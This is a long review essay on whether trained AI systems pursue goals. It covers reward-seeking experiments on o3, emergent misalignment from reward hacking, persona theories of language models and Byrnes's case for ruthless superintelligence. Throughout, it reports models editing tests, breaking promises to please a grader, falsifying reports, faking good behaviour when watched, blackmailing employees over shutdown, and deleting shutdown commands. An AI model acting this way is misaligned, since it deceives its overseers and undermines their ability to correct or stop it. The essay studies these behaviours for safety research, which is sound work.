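Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task, such as eating pizza, to completing the task without reward. Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents like this, because each step strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded behaviour. For example, if a model passes its tests by working out fair pairings, it gets better at working out fair pairings. Reward could become the model's goal only if thinking about reward regularly guided its successful attempts.

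Turner also argues that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because reward changes the network that receives it.

Turner's argument is weakest for systems that plan by forecasting reward, as AlphaZero does when it searches for a move. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about methods like the one described above, in which the algorithm adjusts behaviour directly and the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. But even AlphaZero aims for positions it expects to win. If someone changed the scoring so that a loss earned +1, it would keep playing to win until further training changed its forecasts.

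A more serious objection applies to language models, which already know what training is. They have read about reinforcement learning and can guess that a programming problem comes with hidden tests. If guessing what the tests check helps a model pass, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen the guessing. His argument is therefore compatible with a model that pursues reward, and researchers can use it to identify what would have to happen during training to produce one and look for that.

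His definition is also demanding. A model could break promises or ignore its user to get a better score and still not prefer reward to everything else.

### Optimisers inside the trained system

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that there may be two optimisers. The training algorithm searches for weights that score well. The trained network may also be an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, if it searches for plans that score well on an objective of its own. Training scores only the network's behaviour, so the network's objective could be anything that led to good behaviour in training. They compared this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, even though many people now use contraception.

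"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a network is more likely to learn to search through possible plans when its tasks are too varied to store a response to each, because a general planning method then takes up less room. It argues that this is less likely when the network has little time to compute its answer. Some evidence now supports the paper's view. The chess network Leela learned to look ahead although nobody programmed it to, and language models that write out their reasoning can compare several plans before acting. It is harder to find out whether such a system searches for the same thing in different tasks than whether it searches at all.

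The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an inner optimiser that understands its training. It might behave well so that training leaves its objective unchanged, then pursue that objective later. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, because a system that cares only about that task would gain nothing by waiting.

### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

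An early experiment showed an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved the agent to mazes with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

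In a training maze with 4 keys and 8 chests, an agent can open at most 4 chests, and it needs every key to do so. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would therefore do about as well as one that wanted only to open chests. In a maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent that valued keys would waste time collecting 4 keys it couldn't use.

The agent had learned to treat something useful as valuable in itself. This matters for the ambition model because money, access and influence are useful in many tasks, as keys are in this maze. Training on such tasks could give a system a final goal of having money, access or influence, without natural selection or anyone intending it. The experiment used a small agent in a simple game, so it shows only that training can lead an agent to value a means as an end.

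The reward can also be wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. If the designers of the maze had added a small reward for each key, the reward itself would have encouraged collecting useless keys. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

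One way to tell these two failures apart is to score the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. The circling boat scores well, so its reward was wrong and its designers needed a better one. The key collector scores badly, which shows that it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Its designers needed to include mazes with spare keys in its training.

Language models readily learn to exploit mistakes in their rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four games, each with a different kind of loophole, such as a misleading measure of success or a chance for the model to grade its own work. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

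### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the request indicated that the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's output, rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4.

They call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model has some idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a system can do either without the other. The circling boat was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if it thinks of faking a test result and decides against it because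 a grader would probably notice.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This drop is hard to interpret, because the models may put less weight on their score, or they may predict that cheating would lower it.

### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

When the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave the same way. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore tried to change what a model believed about its grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes how they did this using two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a one-line "comprehension" and a longer loop.

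They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents showed an AI system acting on these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming problems and calculated

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when only the grader prefers them − rate when only users prefer them

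A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows users' preferences has a negative gap. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to attribute the same preference to others.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. It did less well with the user-pleasing model on three other sets of problems, where that model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader.

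They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of problems, grew during training. For comparison, they set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against each other. Those gaps changed much less, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

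In one task that tested honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its work without that tool. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

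| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. So it already behaved as if finishing was what counted, and a new belief about the grader was enough to make it mostly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator.

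Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the list-building choice, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

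Nearly all of this evidence comes from short programming tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked for. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an openly documented model, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That might mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the documents didn't work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to adjust their own documents many times.

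Some evidence comes from inside other models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, which is the condition under which Turner's mechanism would strengthen it.

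### Why varied training may favour it

Suppose developers have enough computing power for 1,000 training steps. A skill that helps with only one kind of task can gain from 100 steps if they spread the training evenly over 10 kinds, but from only one step if they spread it over 1,000. A strategy that helps with every kind of task, such as working out what the grader will reward, can gain from all 1,000 steps in both cases. More varied training therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones.

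*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In it, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate by the end, however rare that reasoning was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on different training pipelines and models. Such measurements could show whether variety has the same effect in real systems.

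Doing what the user asked also works in nearly every situation. It earns the same reward as reward-seeking whenever the grader scores what the user wanted, so variety in training doesn't favour reward-seeking by itself. Reward-seeking gains the advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because only a reward-seeker will reliably take the higher score. Better graders should therefore help, although they can't remove reward-seeking that has already developed. Training in more situations would have fixed the key collector, but it may not work here, because a reward-seeker that judges its grader correctly does well in all of them.

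Training might favour targets other than reward in the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do well under selection. A model might care about its score, for example, or about whatever makes developers keep and deploy it. These two motivations would lead to different behaviour if developers discarded models that scored suspiciously well.

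### When learned cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They first taught a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that it appears to have succeeded. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that were vulnerable to these tricks.

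Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its scores on every measure of misalignment began to rise. It became more likely to deceive, to take harmful actions as an agent, and to fake good behaviour, although the training had not directly rewarded any of these.

Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not in agentic tasks. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* says this happened because the model had learned to behave when it sensed someone was observing it. A simpler explanation is that the training covered only conversations, so the model learned how to behave only in those.

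In the most informative result, the broader misalignment almost disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model was still rewarded for the same tricks, so this is hard to explain if a system simply comes to want whatever earned it reward. What the model learned also depended on what the cheating meant in context, perhaps because a permitted trick is weaker evidence of the character of whoever uses it. The result supports Turner's view that reward is a means of changing a network and doesn't by itself determine the goal the network ends up with.

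Developers can also create a reward-seeking goal on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit them, so that other researchers could practise finding a hidden objective. This shows that such a goal is possible, but not how often it arises by accident.

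### Telling the products of training apart

Suppose developers train the chess club's system by rewarding it when members rate their week's chess highly. Training might give the system the goal they intended, which is for members to enjoy their chess. It might make the system seek high ratings, or give it a different goal, such as having as many games played as possible, because busy weeks got better ratings. Or the system might have only a bundle of habits, such as pairing players of similar strength and sending friendly reminders. All four could earn the same ratings in training, but new situations would separate them:

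| What training produced | The system could edit the ratings unnoticed | It learns that nobody will rate this week | Members are tired and want fewer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Leaves them alone | Works as before | Schedules fewer |
| Reward-seeking | Edits them | Has no clear reason to do the job well | Schedules fewer if that improves the ratings |
| Different goal (more games) | Edits them only if that leads to more games | Schedules as many as before | Keeps scheduling games |
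| Bundle of habits | Probably doesn't consider it | Works as before | Sends the usual reminders |

No single column separates all four. For example, habits and the intended goal produce the same behaviour when the ratings stop, and differ only when the usual methods no longer serve the members. A system could also be a mixture of them. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might try to please users in conversation and graders in programming tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that wants to do well in training and evaluations.

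These tests also fail if the system recognises them. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that a grader and the users preferred different styles of code, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. It might have chosen that style because it cared about users, or because it guessed that doing so would score best.

### What reward-seeking implies for the optimiser model

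The late version of o3 is better described as an optimiser than as a bundle of habits. When its belief about what would score well changed, it adjusted both its code style and its honesty to match. LeCun's claim that trained systems ignore their objective doesn't fit this behaviour. But o3 pursued what it believed the grader would reward, which can differ from what the grader does reward, so a forecaster who has read only the reward function could still predict its behaviour wrongly.

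The evidence gives less support to the ambition model. Schoen, of Apollo Research, says that the grader in these models' reasoning doesn't seem to be a person or other human authority, and that in some environments the models search for a literal grader. This doesn't look like a wish for admiration or rank. However, the measurement can't show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, which could be ambitious.

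Reward-seeking also need not lead to relentlessly pursuing power. In the training step described above, the algorithm compares attempts at one problem. If a system gave up reward on that problem to gain more on later ones, that attempt would have a low advantage and become less likely. This favours a system that cares about its score on the current task. Such a system would have a reason to delete a shutdown command that took effect before the scoring, but not one that took effect afterwards. As developers train models on tasks that last for days, more possible interruptions will come before the scoring.

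## Humanlike characters in language models

Before developers start rewarding a language model, pretraining teaches it to predict a vast amount of human writing, most of it by and about people who want things. Some researchers therefore think the best guide to a model's behaviour is the character it has learned to play. That character might be kind, lazy or ambitious.

### How predicting text teaches a model characters

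Karvonen's chess model estimated the players' skill because weak players and masters make different moves. A model that predicts all kinds of text has to estimate much more. For example, estimating what a speaker believes and wants helps it continue a political speech. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because both kinds of writing reflect the same values.

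*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a mixture of personas that takes on whichever personality fits the text so far. Later training teaches the model to answer in one consistent voice, and the model loses much of this flexibility.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop these ideas into a theory of AI assistants. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. On this view, the network is like an author. It is reasonable to ask what the Assistant wants, just as readers ask what Hamlet wants, though it may be a mistake to ask this about the network itself.

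One example is a story completed by a pretrained Claude model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. To write David, the model had to represent his ambition, even though it had no career of its own.

### How later training selects a character

Marks and colleagues suggest asking, about any training example, what sort of character would give this answer in this situation. They predict that training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the theory, each example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and the model updates by the ordinary rule of probability:

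new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give the answer

Suppose a pretrained model gives a 90% weight to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. When a user asks for a program, the careful programmer leaves a security hole once in a thousand times, the careless one once in twenty and the malicious one half the time. Developers then train the model on answers that contain security holes:

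| Character | Weight before training | After one insecure answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 48% | 92% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three programmers would have supplied it about equally often, so the weights would hardly change.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The same reasoning would explain why Anthropic's cheating model stayed mostly well behaved after researchers told it that cheating was acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to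 act from being praised for playing a bully in a school play, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

Another model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. This makes sense if the model had inferred that it was playing someone from the nineteenth century. If training only strengthened habits, the model should have used more old bird names without changing its answer about the number of states.

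The strict version of this view, that later training only selects among existing characters, is probably too simple, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Later training creates some internal representations that the pretrained model lacked, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. Small models trained on difficult chess puzzles also seem to have gained abilities from scratch, which selection alone would not explain.

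### Evidence from inside the network

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Strengthening the pattern for flattery, for example, makes the model flatter more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such patterns in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these still largely worked for steering the model after its later training. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as from that of the finished versions.

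These findings support the claim that later training draws on traits the model already has. The best example is a study of GPT-4o that Marks and colleagues cite. Training on narrow bad behaviour made the model broadly misaligned, and the researchers found an internal feature they could use to strengthen or suppress the misbehaviour. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

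This evidence may be biased. Researchers may find it easier to interpret representations learned from human text than ones that first form during reinforcement learning. If so, they will mostly find the humanlike parts of a network, even if much of it is unlike a person.

### Whether the character is in charge

Knowing the Assistant's character might not be enough to predict the whole system, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the network would be an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. AI researchers often draw this creature as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network would resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant, and only the character would have any goals.

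In an intermediate case that matters more for the optimiser model, the system as a whole could optimise an objective that none of its characters has. If the chess club rewards its system for keeping members online, the network might learn to play a friendly coach and to switch to a boastful rival whenever a member seems about to leave. Neither character wants to keep anyone online, but the system would optimise for that by switching between them.

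Switching between characters could also let a model deceive people without simulating a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a well-informed person who lies, or, whenever the Olympics come up, it could switch to simulating someone whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character's denial would be sincere, so researchers looking for a dishonest personality would not find one.

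One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that is not in its voice. Researchers wrote a message from a user who flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless question about dice (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails), and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained version typically gave each result about an even chance. The difference could mean that the network has preferences of its own, as a believer in the shoggoth might say, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever else the network writes.

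Other behaviour is evidence against the network having strong hidden goals. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using chat formatting, the model continued the request as if it were text in a computer file. An agent with plans of its own would have little reason to do that.

Heavy reinforcement learning could make language models less like human characters. AlphaZero became a formidable player without any human characters to draw on, so training can create a goal-directed system from scratch. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their theory was no less useful afterwards. Their theory has more difficulty explaining the late version of o3, which changed how honest it was to suit its grader. That model could still be a character, since a student who cares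 only about grades might behave the same way, but researchers could describe such a character just as well by its objective.

### Amodei's case against the single-minded optimiser

Amodei uses the research on personas to dispute one argument for expecting AI to seize power. The argument is that developers train models on many kinds of tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and the models therefore learn to seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. If training mainly selects among humanlike motivations, a model may finish training with a decent character and no special interest in power.

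Incentives don't depend on anyone's psychology, as a defender of the argument can point out. If a second server would help the chess club's system finish its work, it would help whether the system was kind or cold. But agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. A model trained to write programs may recognise that extra computers would help and still keep thinking about the program.

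The reply is stronger for future systems than for present ones. If a model could gain little by seizing power, the fact that it doesn't try is weak evidence about its character. Amodei accepts that AI systems will have a much wider range of possible actions, including ways to deceive people, once they become more powerful than humans.

His own position is therefore not very reassuring. He expects models to develop many strange behaviours, some persistent and some destructive, and he thinks longer tasks will require more coherent models. A forecaster who looked only for power-seeking would miss several ways a model could become dangerous. A model that has read stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by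 defeating everyone else.

### Ambition as a matter of personality

Amodei also suggests that a model could have a power-hungry personality picked up from fiction or from pretraining in general. He compares such a model to people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. This would be ambition in the strict sense, because the model would have power as a final goal.

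A model could therefore learn the desire to rule from people, without having evolved it. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment.

A power-hungry character would behave differently from a system that seeks power as a means to a goal. If the chess club's system wanted control of the server only for the games, it would have no use for authority over the club's newsletter, but a character who liked being in charge might want that too. The character might also boast about its plans, as villains in stories do, whereas an efficient optimiser would keep quiet. Its ambition might disappear when a different conversation brought out a different character. The coffee robot's reason to disable its switch, by contrast, lasts as long as the coffee is undelivered and the switch is a threat.

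The remedies differ as well. A penalty for touching the switch can outweigh an instrumental reason to touch it, but it doesn't make a character less domineering. Developers would have to change the character, possibly by changing the pretraining text. In a study that Marks and colleagues cite, adding descriptions of malign AI to that text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

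Writing about optimisers has given language models a character to imitate. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea presumably came from discussions of AI risk. Because the opening strongly suggested a villain, the result is poor evidence that the model had a hidden goal. A model playing a villain could still do damage if it had access to real tools.

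Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that explains the values and character the company hopes Claude will have. Amodei hoped that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the spirit of the constitution. He has a commercial interest in that hope, though his essay also describes failures, including tests in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. A model could do this because it has taken on a character who fears death or because it calculates that a shutdown would leave its work unfinished, and the blackmail alone does not show which.

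### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that the good character of today's models is no guide to superintelligence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its purposes, and would not care who lived or died. "Sociopath" is a word for a kind of person, but his prediction belongs to the optimiser model, because the system he describes need not enjoy status or command. His argument has five premises:

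1. An AI that does something very impressive, such as founding and running an innovative company for years, is not acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know.
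4. A superintelligence would go far beyond what people already know.
5. A consequentialist AI is ruthless unless its makers find a way to prevent it, and nobody yet knows how.
6. Therefore, superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

Byrnes believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that this is why they are not ruthless. So he and Amodei agree about much of the evidence from current models. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, one closer to the human brain, but he thinks the conclusion would also hold if someone extended language models to superintelligence.

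It is hard to deny that an AI's success at something like building a company needs an explanation, since random actions wouldn't achieve it, but the explanation need not lie inside the AI. For example, a laboratory could test ten thousand of a model's suggestions and keep the three that work. Together, the laboratory and the model would find things that neither could find alone, but the people running the tests would do most of the searching for good outcomes.

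### Whether imitation and search are the only options

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* proposed other routes. A model might think about a problem for a long time, write up its best work and learn from that, or programmers might write software that combines many calls to a language model. Byrnes replied that a model learning from its own work would also learn from its mistakes, and that these would compound until the model produced nonsense. He argued that the second route would require keeping whole new sciences in the model's context window, where he thinks language models handle unfamiliar complexity badly.

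He also says that if another promising approach existed, he would probably have heard of it. This is some evidence that alternatives are scarce, but it doesn't rule them out. The two categories overlap in practice. For example, a scientist learns methods by copying a supervisor and then uses them to search for a result. The habits she copied may include reporting failed experiments honestly.

### Whether imitation can reach new knowledge

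Byrnes explains the limit of imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside training data. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do anything comparable. They can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process that changed the person.

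A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they invent things, so a model that fails in the box is a poor imitator. Byrnes accepts that models capture a deep knowledge of what people do, but maintains that for lasting discovery a model would also have to keep changing its weights as it learned and have some standard for which new ideas to keep. He argues that this standard would act as an objective and, after enough learning, would outweigh everything the model had absorbed from people, including their kindness.

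Unsolved mathematical problems are a partial test of whether a language model can only repeat what people have already worked out, because a model that solves one cannot be reproducing a solution it has read. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on such problems.

Byrnes's claim is narrower, because it concerns centuries of new fields built on one another, which is much more than a single important proof. Mathematics also has an unusually good standard of success, since a computer can check a formal proof. Suppose a model that imitates mathematicians has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof. If it makes a million independent attempts and a program checks each one, it has about a 63% chance of finding a proof. If it succeeded, it would have gone beyond human knowledge by imitation and filtering, without wanting anything from the world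 outside mathematics.

Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught the models ways of reasoning that a pretrained model would almost never produce. Byrnes could then count any new proofs as a success for search. But if the models remained well behaved outside mathematics, he would also have to explain why they weren't ruthless. A new proof alone isn't enough to determine how much each kind of learning contributed.

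Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning made a model's written reasoning unreadable and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if models started to produce results that their pretrained versions had essentially no chance of reaching, however cleverly anyone sampled from them. These tests make his view easier to check than most forecasts about superintelligence.

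### Whether search makes a system ruthless

Byrnes calls algorithms that search for the best outcome "ruthless-ifiers". If a designer gives one the goal that a person should be happy, it searches for whatever makes that most probable, which might be forcibly drugging the person. Training it not to lie teaches it not to get caught lying, because training can only punish the lies that someone detects. He says people who built such systems before language models became dominant will confirm this from experience.

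Humans are the most obvious counterexample, because they pursue distant goals well enough to build civilisations, yet most are not sociopaths. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, such as caring about friends and wanting their approval, and that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an AI. He is working on the problem and thinks it probably has a solution, so his conclusion is partly a forecast that the companies will build superintelligence before anyone finds one.

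A commenter pointed out that a planner evaluates its own internal picture of the future, and that this evaluation could give weight to keeping promises or being loyal, so that a search would look for loyal plans. But the commenter also noted that a powerful search might find a plan that scores highly on the system's measure of loyalty without being loyal.

Another objection is that people are good at noticing when someone is only pretending to care, so real affection may have been the easiest way for our ancestors to keep allies. AI developers can detect pretence even better, because they can watch everything a system does and look inside it. Byrnes replies that a clever ruthless system can copy any behaviour that works, including a friend's. He adds that developers who penalise the suspicious thoughts they find may teach the system to hide them. The outcome would depend on whether detection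 improves as fast as the systems' ability to deceive, which neither side can establish by argument.

Developers could also continue character training for as long as a system learns. If they trained a good character once and then gave the system 1,000 times as much training on results, character training would be about 0.1% of the total. If they made character training 5% of all later training, its share would stay at about 5%. This addresses Byrnes's point that a good character would become ever more diluted, although 5% of the training need not mean 5% of the influence. One commenter thought it more likely than not that character training could keep AI systems based on language models nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

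### Whether a humanlike AI would be safer

Humanlike systems would be easier to predict, because people have long experience of predicting each other. If an AI represented deception much as human writing does, researchers would also know what to look for inside it. But we would trust few people with unlimited power, and a faithful copy of a person might react badly to an AI's situation. Marks and colleagues warn that a model could portray the Assistant as resenting menial work it never agreed to do, and that such a character might sabotage its developers.

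Some traits that would make an AI safe are rare in people. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off or modified, and the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself. The chess club would be better off with a system that refused to cheat for a member but let the engineer shut it down. Few fictional characters face their own end calmly, so developers may have to write new examples.

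A mind can be inhuman without being dangerous. A system with odd preferences might do strange things in rare situations and still manage the club's games safely for years. Those preferences would cause a catastrophe only if they came up in a situation the system actually met, gave it a reason to do great harm, and outweighed whatever else it cared about. Systems that face unusual situations more often and search harder for unusual plans are more likely to meet all three conditions.

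The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have defended a design that relies on what language models learn from people. Their "language agents" store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences, and a language model works out how to act on them. The club's engineer could read the goal "Run the games until Friday", correct it, and expect the model to interpret it roughly as a person would, without having to express it as a numerical reward. But the sentence controls the agent only as long as the model acts on it. A model trained by reinforcement learning to score well with a grader might treat the sentence as a clue to what the grader will reward.

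## Measuring how far AI behaviour follows a goal

An engineer who reads "Run the games until Friday" in a language agent's plans still doesn't know how closely the agent will follow that goal. Several groups of researchers have tried to quantify this by comparing the goal with what the agent does. Their results don't all agree, partly because the groups measured different things.

### Predicting behaviour better than chance

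*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. An observer assumes that a system is pursuing a particular utility function, predicts its choices on that basis, and measures how much better the predictions are than random guesses.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The observer doesn't have to assume that the mouse is perfect. Instead, the observer imagines a range of mice, from one that moves at random to one that always finds the cheese, and uses whichever predicts the real mouse best. The score is

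goal-directedness = average of ln(probability given to the move the mouse made) − ln(1/2)

The natural logarithm is written ln, and 1/2 is the probability of each move under random guessing. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives each move it makes a probability of 1, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. At 60%, the score is 0.02. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits of information.

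The measure's full name is maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy measures randomness, and each imagined mouse is as random as it can be for its level of success, so the observer assumes nothing about it beyond its goal and skill. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Scores for separate decisions add up, so ten such choices can score up to 6.9.

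Suppose the chess club's engineer schedules a shutdown on 100 test servers, and the system deletes the command on 80 of them. The system scores 0.19 per decision on the hypothesis that it wants to stay on. If staying on is necessary and sufficient for finishing the games, it gets the same score on the hypothesis that it wants to finish them. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when a system's actions affect a distant goal only through some intermediate step, its behaviour scores at least as high for pursuing the step as for pursuing the goal. We therefore can't use a high score for staying on to distinguish an ambitious system from one that only wants to finish its games.

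The measure can also make a goal look narrower than it is. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's score for the real reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, and the score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

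The score depends heavily on what the observer decides to measure. Any system that responds predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes, and would instead score its effects on something else, such as the server.

### Whether the score is in the eye of the beholder

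*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from problems like these that no such score is objective. The mouse could want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same run through the grid. Adding a competing mouse makes the score harder to calculate, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and would be far too large for a system that deals with a whole chess club.

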